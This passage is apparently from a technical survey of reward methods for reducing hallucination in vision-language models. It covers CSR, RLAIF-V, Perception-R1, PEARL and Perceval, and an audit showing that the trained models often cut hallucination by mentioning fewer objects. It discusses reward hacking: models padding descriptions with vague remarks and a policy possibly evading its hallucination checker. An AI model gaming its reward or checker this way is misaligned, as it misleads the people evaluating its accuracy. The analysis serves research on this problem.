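R<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, the product of the probabilities of its tokens w<sub>t</sub> given the input x. It measures how expected the wording is, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the sentence follows the instruction. A false statement can therefore score well if it is typical of such scenes.

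R<sub>I</sub> is meant to correct for this. It comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns the image v and the sentence s into vectors, F<sub>I</sub>(v) and F<sub>T</sub>(s), and the cosine of the angle between them is larger when the image and sentence match better. Hessel and colleagues proposed this CLIP score in 2021 for grading captions without reference captions.

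The CLIP score has two weaknesses as a reward for perception. First, it is a single number for the whole sentence, so one invented object in an otherwise accurate sentence may lower it only slightly. Second, Zhou and colleagues chose the CLIP scoring model to match the CLIP image encoder in the policy, LLaVA-1.5, so if the encoder loses a detail, neither model can use it.

### How much of the CSR reward is the model's own

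As printed, CSR's formula makes the reward almost entirely external, although the method is called self-rewarding. Suppose a sentence has 15 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and the cosine between image and sentence is 0.30. Then R<sub>T</sub>, the model's own score, is 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or about 0.035, and R<sub>I</sub>, the CLIP score, is 30. After weighting, R<sub>T</sub> contributes 0.0035 and R<sub>I</sub> contributes 27. Even if the model were certain to write the sentence, R<sub>T</sub> would contribute only 0.1, and a difference of just over 0.001 in the cosine would outweigh that.

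The published results do not fit this scale. The mean reward in the first round was 0.489 for preferred responses and 0.455 for rejected ones, but on the printed scale a single sentence would usually earn far more than 1. The experiments that vary the weights don't fit it either. With λ = 0.1, the same sentence would get 3 from CLIP and 0.03 from its probability, so CLIP would still decide nearly every ranking, and changing λ should make little difference. In fact it made a large one:

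| Weight on CLIP (λ) | Captions with an invented object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>) | Invented share of object mentions (CHAIR<sub>i</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 28.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 21.0% | 6.0% |

The training code probably rescales at least one of the scores. Leaving out the factor of 100 would put the CLIP score on the scale of a probability. In the example above, CLIP would then contribute 0.27, still about 77 times as much as the model's own score.

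Another experiment suggests that R<sub>T</sub> does matter. The 7B model's average score across all of Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks was 66.6 before training, 68.5 after training with R<sub>T</sub> alone, 67.5 with R<sub>I</sub> alone and 72.4 with both. If CLIP's score determined nearly every ranking, training with R<sub>I</sub> alone should have done about as well as training with both. So we can't tell from the formulas alone how much of the reward is the model's own. But the model hallucinated less when CLIP had more weight, so CSR is not good evidence that a model can judge its own descriptions.

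### What CSR gained over plain self-rewarding

Zhou and colleagues also tried self-rewarding without CLIP, a method that Yuan and colleagues had introduced for text models. LLaVA writes two responses, a prompt asks it which one is better, and DPO trains on its choices. These are the results for the 7B model on 500 images from COCO:

| Training | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | Average caption length |
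|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 14.9% | 89.0 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 24.0% | 6.7% | – |
| CSR, 1 round | 26.6% | 7.2% | 80.6 |
| CSR, 2 rounds | 23.0% | 6.1% | 82.6 |
| CSR, 3 rounds | 21.0% | 6.0% | 83.3 |
| CSR, 5 rounds | 18.3% | 5.4% | 82.1 |

Plain self-rewarding lowered CHAIR<sub>s</sub> by 24.8 points, and three rounds of CSR lowered it by 27.8, so most of the reduction for this model did not require CLIP. The gap between the two methods was larger for the 13B model, where CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 48.3% to 37.0% with plain self-rewarding and to 28.0% with CSR.

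Asking the model to choose also worked much better than relying mostly on its sentence probabilities, which left CHAIR<sub>s</sub> at 40.8% when λ was 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two methods also generate candidates differently.

Most of CSR's improvement came in the first round. The preference pairs in later rounds gave the model less contrast to learn from, as the gap between the mean rewards of preferred and rejected responses shrank from 0.033 in the first round to 0.027 in the fifth.

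Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of about 7.6% across all benchmarks. The average covers twelve scores, including CHAIR<sub>s</sub> and CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, which are both subtracted from 100 so that higher is better. These two scores account for about 56% of the total gain after three rounds. Much of CSR's reported gain therefore comes from a measure that a model can improve by mentioning fewer objects, and the results do not include recall.

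### RLAIF-V: counting rejected claims

Grading a long description as a whole is hard for an open VLM, so *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the judge answer yes/no questions about single details, which is much easier.

The model first writes several responses to the same prompt with the same settings and different random seeds. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, splits each response into factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a question. "The clock reads around 11:20", for example, becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?". An open VLM, the labeller, looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no". It rejects the claim if "no" is more likely. The score of a response is

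$$S=-n_{\text{rej}}$$

where n<sub>rej</sub> is the number of rejected claims. Any two responses with different scores can form a pair, and the one with fewer rejected claims is preferred. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt. They also drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short, so that preferred and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average.

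Splitting responses into claims made the labels far more accurate. The table compares several ways to label pairs for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Agreement is the share of pairs in which people found the preferred response at least as good as the rejected one. The last column shows the share of the trained model's descriptions on the Object HalBench test that contain an invented object. Before training, that share was 54.5%.

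| Labelling method | Agreement with people | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, 34B labeller | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim by claim, 12B labeller | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| One overall score per response, open labeller | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Existing GPT-4V labels | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training with overall scores produced almost no improvement. Labeller quality also mattered, since the 12B labeller gave a clearly worse result than the 34B one.

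Sampling both responses from the same model also helped, probably because the responses then had no difference in style for DPO to learn. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing the preferred responses with ones that human annotators had corrected. The corrected responses were more accurate, but after training on them, 25.7% of the model's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 10.1% after training on the model's own responses.

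The score's weakness is that it does not penalize omissions. Suppose an image shows a dog, a sofa, a lamp and a book. One response mentions all four but adds a cat that isn't there, so it has one rejected claim and scores −1. Another mentions only the dog and scores 0, so it becomes the preferred response. The length filter does not fully prevent this, because a response can be padded with remarks about the scene's peaceful mood. The splitting step leaves out opinions, so the labeller never checks them.

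Yu and colleagues also tried scoring responses by the share of claims rejected, which would penalise an error less when a response makes many true claims. The resulting labels agreed with people less often than labels based on the number of rejected claims (83.3% vs. 96.7%), and the model trained on them invented objects in more descriptions (27.1% vs. 13.3%). Neither of these measures counts what a response leaves out, so the comparison does not show whether scoring by the number of rejected claims made the model say less.

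### A model that labels for itself

In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues ran four rounds of labelling and DPO, with 4,000 prompts per round. LLaVA-NeXT 34B labelled the data for LLaVA-1.5 7B. OmniLMM 12B, another open VLM, labelled its own data, to test whether a model can improve when no stronger one is available. The table shows results on Object HalBench and on MHumanEval, a set of 146 prompts for which people marked whether each response contained any hallucination.

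| Model | Labeller | Object HalBench, before and after | MHumanEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | – | 13.6% | 45.9% |

The self-labelled model hallucinated less than GPT-4V on both tests. It also improved slightly on MMStar, a general benchmark, from 39.7 to 40.9. After training, LLaVA-1.5 had a lower hallucination rate on Object HalBench than its labeller, which scored 12.6%. A model can therefore learn to write more accurately than its labeller, presumably because the labeller is more reliable at checking claims than at writing them.

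OmniLMM's success is limited evidence for self-judged rewards, for two reasons. Llama still split the responses into claims, so OmniLMM did only the visual checks itself. Yu and colleagues also did not train OmniLMM with the 34B labeller, so it is unknown whether OmniLMM would have done better with that labeller than with its own judgments. LLaVA's weaker results with the 12B labeller than with the 34B one suggest that it may have.

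After training, the model can also score its own responses without a labeller. Yu and colleagues used the reward implicit in DPO, β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>), to choose the best of several samples. The raw reward favoured short responses. When they used OmniLMM's reward to choose among 64 responses from LLaVA, the chosen ones were 7.7 words shorter than average. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens made the chosen responses 3.9 words longer than average. When OmniLMM chose among 16 of its own responses, its hallucination rate on MHumanEval fell further, from 35.6% to 29.5%, but its rate on Object HalBench stayed at 4.5%.

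### An audit at equal recall

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether training on preference pairs had improved the visual perception of four public models or only made them describe less. All four were trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they include the RLAIF-V model trained with the 34B labeller and a CSR model after two rounds of training.

Lee asked each model to describe 500 COCO images in detail. The trained models invented far fewer objects, but they also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there:

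| Model | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | Recall | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93.4 |

A fair comparison has to hold recall constant, so Lee made the untrained model stop earlier. A caption ends when the model outputs a special end token, and each token is selected according to a score called a logit. Adding a constant to the end token's logit makes the caption end sooner, so it mentions fewer objects and recall falls. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> also falls, because longer descriptions tend to contain more invented objects. Lee increased the constant until the untrained model matched the trained model's recall, then compared their CHAIR<sub>i</sub>.

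A single run that generates the full captions gives the result for every constant, because Lee used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The added constant changes nothing until it makes the end token the most likely, so the shorter caption is the original caption cut off at that point.

If H stands for CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, the share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces is

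$$s = 1-\frac{H_{\text{untrained, stopped early}}-H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{untrained}}-H_{\text{trained}}}$$

CSR lowers CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 14.39 to 5.49, an improvement of 8.90 points. When the untrained model stops early enough to match CSR's recall, its CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1.28 points higher than CSR's. Stopping early therefore achieves 1 − 1.28/8.90, or 86%, of the improvement.

A constant chosen on the same images used to compare the models could fit chance features of those images. Lee therefore split the images randomly into halves, chose the constant on one half, and compared the models on the other. Lee then swapped the halves, and did this for five random splits. Lee computed the 95% intervals by resampling the images 1,000 times, and also repeated the test on a held-out set of 500 other COCO images.

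| | CSR, first set | CSR, held-out set | RLAIF-V, first set | RLAIF-V, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full improvement in CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, in points | 8.90 | 9.62 | 11.00 | 11.86 |
| Share reproduced by early stopping | 86% | 74% | 61% | 58% |
| Improvement left at equal recall, in points | 1.28 | 2.46 | 4.26 | 4.99 |
| 95% interval for the improvement left | −0.03 to 2.75 | 1.10 to 3.58 | 2.62 to 6.08 | 3.53 to 6.43 |

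On the first set, the intervals for the shares run from 72% to 100% for CSR and from 48% to 74% for RLAIF-V. CSR's remaining improvement is thus borderline on that set but clearer on the held-out set. RLAIF-V keeps a real advantage on both sets, though it is less than half of the full improvement.

The difference between the two methods is larger on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark. Early stopping reproduced all of CSR's improvement (103%) but only 20% of RLAIF-V's. RLAIF-V's coverage of the objects in AMBER's images had barely fallen, from 51.8% to 50.0%, so early stopping could account for little of its improvement.

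The other two models, trained on pairs based on known answers, had the same problem. CHAIR-DPO learned from a reward based on CHAIR. Its recall fell to 65.1%, and early stopping reproduced 77% of its improvement on the first set and 61% on the held-out set. HA-DPO learned from rejected responses with inserted hallucinations. It improved little and had no measurable advantage at equal recall.

### What the trained models stopped mentioning

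Early stopping is only a comparison here, and the trained models do not work by ending captions early. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the untrained model's, and at equal recall the trained models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened ones. When Lee matched the models by caption length instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the improvement. Checking for shorter captions would therefore have missed most of the effect.

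Making the trained models write longer captions recovered few of the missing objects. Lee did this by lowering the logit of the end token, and kept only the results in which fewer than 5% of captions reached the length limit. RLAIF-V recovered only 2% of its lost recall and CSR only 4%. Nearly all the objects mentioned in the added text were of kinds the caption had already named. For instance, one RLAIF-V caption already named the cake, the person and the tie, and the added sentence described a lovely moment between a bride and groom. This fits the incentive in RLAIF-V's score, which does not penalize vague remarks.

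The untrained model named about 47% of the kinds of object that RLAIF-V and CSR missed. All these models used the same image encoder, so the training had changed what the language model tended to mention.

Lee also tested whether the trained models had learned to use the image. For each object named in the untrained model's captions, Lee measured how much training had changed the log-probability of the name. If training improved a model's perception, it should have lowered the probability of invented objects more than that of real ones, and this difference should shrink when the correct image is replaced with another.

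| Model | Real objects | Invented objects | Difference with the right image | Difference with another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CSR | +0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

RLAIF-V passes the test, but it also became much less likely to mention real objects, which helps explain its lower recall. CSR distinguishes slightly between real and invented objects, whether or not it has the right image, so it may have learned which objects models tend to invent. A model can learn such patterns from preference pairs without using the image. A later method, mDPO, addresses this problem by adding pairs that differ only in the image.

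The results on yes/no questions also suggest that RLAIF-V became more cautious. On the three versions of POPE, it was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the untrained model because it answered yes less often. Lee matched its accuracy almost exactly by making the untrained model answer yes as rarely. CSR's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the untrained model's, although Zhou and colleagues had reported a gain of about 1 point.

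Lee also matched recall by raising that of the trained models instead of lowering the untrained model's. If only the untrained model mentioned an object and it was confident enough about it, the method added a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image" to the trained model's caption. On the held-out set, this brought both trained models to within one point of the untrained model's recall. After the additions, 21.6% of the objects in RLAIF-V's captions and 25.8% of those in CSR's were invented, compared with 26.9% for the untrained model, when each kind of object was counted once per caption. RLAIF-V therefore kept a 5.2-point advantage (95% interval 3.9 to 6.6) and CSR a 1.1-point advantage (0.2 to 2.1). More than half of the added objects were wrong, so the method is more useful as a second test at equal recall than as a way to write captions.

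RLAIF-V did better than CSR in both tests, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of using external rather than self-judged rewards. CSR used CLIP as well as the model's own probabilities, and the two methods also differ in their prompts and training. The self-labelled OmniLMM model would be a better test, but Lee did not include it.

The audit covers only one base model, one prompt and objects, so RLAIF-V's claim checks may have improved descriptions of colours or positions, which it did not measure. The remaining improvements could also be smaller than Lee's figures, because on AMBER, at the same coverage, the untrained model invented fewer objects when asked for a brief description than when its output was stopped early.

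### What later methods changed

Later methods rely more on the model's own checks, because a model can often reject its own mistakes when asked about them directly. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability in a method called self-reflection preference optimisation. The model describes an image, then answers short yes/no questions about the facts in its description. It ranks its descriptions by how often these answers contradict them, and DPO then trains the model on the resulting pairs.

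Han and colleagues checked 100 such answers by hand for each of two models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are the percentages of answers that were correct:

| Subject of the question | When the model said no | When the model said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object exists | 94% | 97% |
| An attribute, such as colour or number | 80% | 82% |
| A relation, such as position or contact | 77% | 74% |

Each percentage comes from only part of the 100 answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but the model was clearly better at checking objects than relations. When it rejected a relation in its own description, it was wrong nearly a quarter of the time, so training would sometimes penalise true statements.

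On AMBER, the method lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 36.4% to 10.3%. Han and colleagues contrast it with RLAIF-V, which they describe as dependent on additional models. The difference is smaller than this description suggests, because in RLAIF-V, OmniLMM had already checked its own claims with yes/no questions.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, give another reason to prefer a model's own judgement. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model with much better perception. LLaVA got worse at POPE the more descriptions it trained on. Their explanation is that the descriptions contained details that LLaVA couldn't see, so it learned to guess.

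They also measured how well LLaVA detects objects it has invented. For every invented object in its captions of 500 COCO images, they asked LLaVA whether the object was in the image and deleted it from the caption if the answer was no. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the invented share of object mentions fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. These figures imply that LLaVA rejected only about 39% of its invented mentions. Its "no" answers may usually be right, as Han and colleagues found, but they are too rare to catch most of its errors. The test also included only invented objects, so it did not measure how many real ones LLaVA would have rejected.

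The method of Chen and colleagues, OSCAR, builds responses sentence by sentence, as CSR does, but looks further ahead. A sentence may be true and still lead the model to invent something later. OSCAR therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations and passes their final scores back to the earlier sentences. Each sentence gets the sum of two rewards:

- **Process reward:** the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image.
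- **Outcome reward:** a score for the complete response that the model would write from that point on. It is 0 if the response mentions any object missing from COCO's annotations. Otherwise it is a rating from 0 to 1 for logic, fluency and lack of repetition.

OSCAR pairs the best complete response with the worst. It also pairs each sentence of the best response with the worst alternative at the same point, if their values differ enough. One image therefore yields several pairs for DPO, some of which show exactly where a response went wrong. After each round of training, the updated model generates new pairs.

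Chen and colleagues call the method self-calibration, but its outcome reward depends on human annotations. These annotations protect the reward from the model's failure to reject its own hallucinations, but only for the kinds of object that COCO covers, and they limit training to annotated images.

Neither method removes the incentive to say less. A description can leave out half the objects without contradicting the answers to Han and colleagues' yes/no questions, and it passes OSCAR's check as long as the objects it mentions are real. Lee suggests building pairs from responses with similar recall and rewarding a model for each real object it mentions, but researchers have yet to test either remedy on these models.

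## Checklists of visual facts and trained claim checkers

RLAIF-V's score counts false claims but ignores what a description leaves out. A checklist reward credits the model for each listed fact it reports, so it accounts for omissions but ignores false claims. Perception-R1 adds this kind of credit to the outcome reward in GRPO. PEARL has the model answer short questions about the image and uses the results to scale the update. Perceval trains a separate VLM to find false claims and penalises the words in them. All three depend on a stronger proprietary model for their references.

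### Perception-R1: facts taken from correct solutions

Xiao and colleagues built Perception-R1 on Geometry3K, which has 2,101 training problems with figures. (An unrelated method by En Yu and colleagues has the same name.) They prepared the facts in two steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved each problem. They kept a solution only if its final answer was right, which left 1,442 problems.
2. Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model, read each solution and listed the visual facts in it. For the chord problem, the list includes "GE = 10" and "GE is perpendicular to DF".

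Taking the facts from solutions limits the checklist to what matters for the problem, because solutions rarely mention details such as the colour of a line.

During training, Qwen2.5-32B also serves as the judge. It reads the policy's response and decides, for each of the m listed facts, whether the response states it accurately (o<sub>j</sub> = 1) or not (o<sub>j</sub> = 0). The visual reward is the share of facts that pass, and it joins three other terms:

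$$r_v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}o_j,\qquad r=\alpha r_f+\beta r_a+\gamma r_v+r_p$$

Here r<sub>f</sub> rewards the correct format and r<sub>a</sub> the correct answer. The term r<sub>p</sub> penalises repeated phrases, because the visual reward made the model repeat itself. The final model uses γ = 0.7, so a response that states three of four facts earns 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 for perception.

The exact weight γ on the visual reward had little effect on average scores, which were 52.6 with γ = 0.1, 53.0 with 0.7 and 52.5 with 0.9. GRPO's normalisation helps explain this. If every response in a group has the right answer and the other terms are equal, the rewards differ only in γr<sub>v</sub>, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ. For example, visual scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 then give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive γ.

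### Did outcome-only training already improve perception?

The case for a visual reward rests partly on the hand-marked sample of 50 MathVista problems, where outcome-only training did not significantly improve how well models read images. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B read four images correctly only after training and two only before (p = 0.69, McNemar's test). Qwen2-VL-7B had five such gains and one loss (p = 0.22). The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if gains and losses were equally likely.

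Perception-R1 read 30 images correctly, compared with 22 for the untrained model on the same problems. It correctly read ten images that the untrained model misread, and misread two that the untrained model read correctly (p = 0.04). The more relevant comparison is with the outcome-only model, which read 24 images correctly, but the paper reports no test of that difference.

A larger test suggests that outcome-only training helps perception a little. *Seeing with You* sorted errors on WeMath, a benchmark of about 1,740 visual mathematics problems, and found that outcome-only training cut perception errors by 7.6%, much less than it cut reasoning errors.

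### How much the visual reward added

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same problems with different parts of the reward. The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks and four general benchmarks.

| Training | Average | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 47.4 | 37.0 |
| Outcome reward | 50.6 | 51.3 | 38.2 |
| Outcome reward and repetition penalty | 51.7 | 53.0 | 40.1 |
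| Outcome reward and visual reward | 51.6 | 52.6 | 40.6 |
| All three (Perception-R1) | 53.0 | 54.3 | 42.4 |

Perception-R1 beat the outcome reward by 2.4 points, but the repetition penalty alone accounts for about 1 point of this, and adding the visual reward gained another 1.4. On versions of MathVerse and MMMU-Pro that print the question inside the image, Perception-R1 beat the outcome reward by about 3 points.

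To test robustness, Xiao and colleagues flipped 20% of the judge's decisions at random, and the average fell from 53.0 to 51.5. They point out that this is still above the 50.6 reached with the outcome reward. But in the same table, the model reached 51.7 with the repetition penalty and no visual reward, so this much noise may have removed the whole benefit of the visual facts.

The quality of the judge mattered too. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the trained model scored 46.1 on MathVerse, below its score before training. Xiao and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-VL-32B as a judge, giving it the image and the response but no list of facts, and asked for a score between 0 and 1. This score levelled off after about 100 steps while answer accuracy fell behind that of Perception-R1, and the final average was 51.0. A fixed list made it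 harder for the policy to earn a high reward without reading the figure correctly.

The method also worked when Xiao and colleagues repeated the procedure on 16,800 questions without geometry, mainly from collections of icons and charts. The average score was 2.1 points higher than with the outcome reward on the same questions.

Comparisons by other groups are less favourable to Perception-R1. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) retrained several methods on Geometry3K with equal settings. Perception-R1 averaged 34.8 at 3 billion parameters and 41.3 at 7 billion, slightly below outcome-only GRPO at 35.2 and 42.0. This shows that Perception-R1 does not always beat outcome-only training, but it is weak evidence about longer training, because they made only one pass over the data, about 16 updates, whereas Xiao and colleagues made 25 passes. In *Seeing with You*,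 Perception-R1-7B, trained on 1,442 questions, averaged 45.5, the same as an outcome-only model trained on 39,000 and slightly more than Vision-SR1 at 44.9.

### PEARL: a checklist that scales the update

Perception-R1 scores what the model happens to write in its solution. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEARL, which tests perception separately. Before training, GPT-4.1 turns each problem and its answer into a checklist of simple questions with short answers. For the chord problem, one question might be "What length is marked on GE?", with the answer 10.

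At each training step, the policy sees the image and all K checklist questions in a single prompt and answers them without reasoning first. It does this G times (five in the experiments), and a rule marks each answer right or wrong. The average over all questions and all attempts is

$$\bar R_p=\frac{1}{GK}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_p^{i,j}$$

If this average is 0, PEARL skips the original problem for that step. Otherwise the policy writes five solutions, an outcome reward scores them, and PEARL scales their advantages:

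$$\hat A_r\leftarrow\hat A_r\cdot\min(\bar R_p,\,0.5)$$

Adding the checklist score to the reward would not change the update. The checklist answers and the solutions are sampled separately, so all solutions to a problem share one average checklist score. Suppose four solutions earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the checklist score is 0.6. Adding it raises the rewards to 1.6, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6, but it also raises their mean by 0.6, so the advantages stay at +1, +1, −1 and −1. Multiplying the advantages by the checklist score does change the update. A score of 0.2 shrinks them to +0.2, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, so the model learns less from a problem whose image it mostly misreads.

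A multiplier also never changes which solutions the update favours. Perception-R1 adds its score to the reward, so a response with a wrong answer can recover some of the lost reward by stating many facts. In PEARL, which multiplies instead, reading the image well cannot compensate for a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gate that stops the model from learning to reason from a failed reading, but it closes completely only when every checklist answer is wrong. With four questions and five attempts, one right answer out of 20 still allows an update at 0.05 of its original size. Above 0.5 the multiplier stays constant, so a problem with half its checklist right counts as much as one with a perfect score.

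The gate also treats all solutions to a problem alike. If the policy usually reads GE correctly, a solution that relies on a nonexistent segment RG and still reaches 24 gets the same positive advantage as a sound one. PEARL can reduce learning from images that the model generally misreads, but it can't identify which individual solutions are based on a misreading.

### What the gate contributed

PEARL also trains the policy directly on the checklist. It computes a second set of advantages from the checklist scores of the individual attempts and adds a GRPO objective that uses them, with a weight of 0.1. This objective still provides a signal when all solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong, so PEARL keeps such problems as long as the checklist scores are not all perfect or all zero.

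Zhang and colleagues added the parts one after another to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and averaged accuracy over six reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 44.2 |
| Adding the objective for checklist answers | 45.8 |
| Also keeping more problems and dropping the KL penalty | 46.7 |
| Also skipping and scaling (full PEARL) | 47.9 |

The gate thus added 1.2 of the 3.7 points that PEARL gained over GRPO. The gate seems to depend on the direct training on the checklist, because the average was only 44.8 when Zhang and colleagues set the weight of that objective to 0. A weight of 1 was too high and gave an average of 45.2.

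Training only on checklists from Geometry3K raised the 7B model's average from 40.1 to 42.4. Training only on the original problems raised it to 43.0, and PEARL raised it to 45.4. The checklists alone helped the 3B model much less, raising its average from 31.8 to 32.8, compared with 35.3 for the problems alone.

Larger and newer models gained less from PEARL. Its lead over GRPO fell from 5.0 points at 3 billion parameters to 1.4 at 32 billion (56.0 against 54.6). On Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5. Part of the advantage over GRPO comes from changes unrelated to perception. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters problems and drops the KL penalty, scored 45.1. PEARL beat DAPO by 2.8 points and GRPO by 3.7 at that size.

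### Sending the checklist reward to the image encoder

Cho and colleagues object that GRPO updates the image encoder, connector and language model with the same advantage. If the encoder supplies the right information but the language model miscalculates, the update penalises both. Their method trains only the encoder on the checklist, and trains the connector and language model on the final answer.

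The sign of their checklist reward is positive if the model answers more than 70% of a checklist correctly and negative otherwise. The size depends on how strongly the answers support that verdict. Starting from a uniform prior over the model's true accuracy φ, they compute the probability that φ exceeds 0.7:

$$p^*=\Pr(\phi>0.7\mid s,K),\qquad S=\pm\,|2p^*-1|$$

Here, s is the number of right answers out of K. With four questions, four right answers give a reward of about +0.66, but three give only +0.06, since three out of four is weak evidence of an accuracy above 70%. Zero right answers give almost −1. GRPO then compares these rewards within a group. Cho and colleagues also multiply the result by a weight that is largest when half of the model's solutions to the original problem are right and zero when all or none are.

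Their method averaged 37.2 at 3 billion parameters and 44.0 at 7 billion, about 2 points above GRPO at both sizes. With a Perception-R1-style reward for the encoder, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.2. When both objectives trained every part of the model, the average dropped to 34.0, below GRPO.

That last result is hard to reconcile with PEARL, which also trains the whole model on both objectives and gains from it. The recipes differ in weighting, data and length of training, and any of these could explain the different results. Cho and colleagues did not run PEARL because its training code was unavailable.

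### Perceval: a checker that finds the false words

A gate that treats all solutions alike leaves the chord problem unsolved, because the fault lies in a few words of one solution. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a checker called Perceval to find those words. A process reward model scores the steps of a response instead of only its result, and Perceval does this for statements about the image. Its training has four stages:

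1. The researchers collect questions, mostly from visual search datasets, where the task is to find a small object in a large image. They add a few mathematical and general questions.
2. Qwen2.5-VL answers them, three times each. Its mistakes are realistic examples of hallucination.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks every response step by step against the image and marks the errors.
4. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL to reproduce these checks.

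Given an image, a question and a response, Perceval goes through the response's claims about the image and compares each with what is visible. It then outputs either a statement that the response is correct or a list of the exact strings that are wrong. A program finds these strings in the response and sets a mask m<sub>i,t</sub> to 1 for every token inside them and 0 elsewhere. The advantage of token t in response i becomes

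$$\hat A'_{i,t}=\hat A_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|\hat A_i|$$

With α = 0.1, a response with an advantage of +1 keeps +1 on its unflagged tokens and gets +0.9 on the flagged ones. A response with an advantage of −1 gets −1.1 on the flagged tokens. The absolute value ensures that flagged tokens always get a lower advantage than the rest of the response.

Perceval's penalty is mild. If Perceval flagged "RG" in a solution that reached 24, the update would still make those tokens more likely, only by less than the rest. The penalty also scales with the advantage, so it disappears when the whole group is right or wrong. Unlike Perception-R1's added score, it therefore can't separate four correct solutions by how accurately they describe the figure.

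Too large a penalty lowered the model's score. On V*, a visual search benchmark, the 3B model scored 80.1 with no penalty, 81.7 with α = 0.03, 83.3 with α = 0.1 and 78.5 with α = 0.3. Min and colleagues suggest that the flagged strings contain harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, which a strong penalty also discourages.

Min and colleagues used Perceval only on the perception questions in their training data and plain GRPO on the rest. The 3B checker supervised the 3B policy, and the 7B checker supervised the 7B policy.

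| Test | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (visual search) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday photos) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Most scores rose, including those in mathematics, where training did not use Perceval. The gains on V* are less certain than they look, because the benchmark has only 191 images. The 3B model got six more answers right, and the 7B model got four more.

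Perceval can also correct responses after training. When it finds an error, a program cuts the response off just before the error, and the policy continues from there. Up to 16 rounds of this raised the 3B model's score on V* to 89.5, compared with 85.9 for a majority vote over 16 responses.

### What a stable curve can prove

A policy trained against a checker might learn to write false claims that the checker misses. To test for this, Min and colleagues plotted how the share of responses in which Perceval found a hallucination changed during training. The share fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that the plateau shows there was no significant reward hacking, because a policy learning to deceive the checker would have kept pushing the share down.

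The plateau rules out the possibility that the policy learned to evade the checker so thoroughly that the flags disappeared. It doesn't show that the initial fall came from better perception, because the policy would also get fewer flags if it made fewer claims about the image or replaced errors that Perceval catches with errors that it misses. A continued fall would not have proved deception either, since a policy that kept getting better at reading images would produce the same curve.

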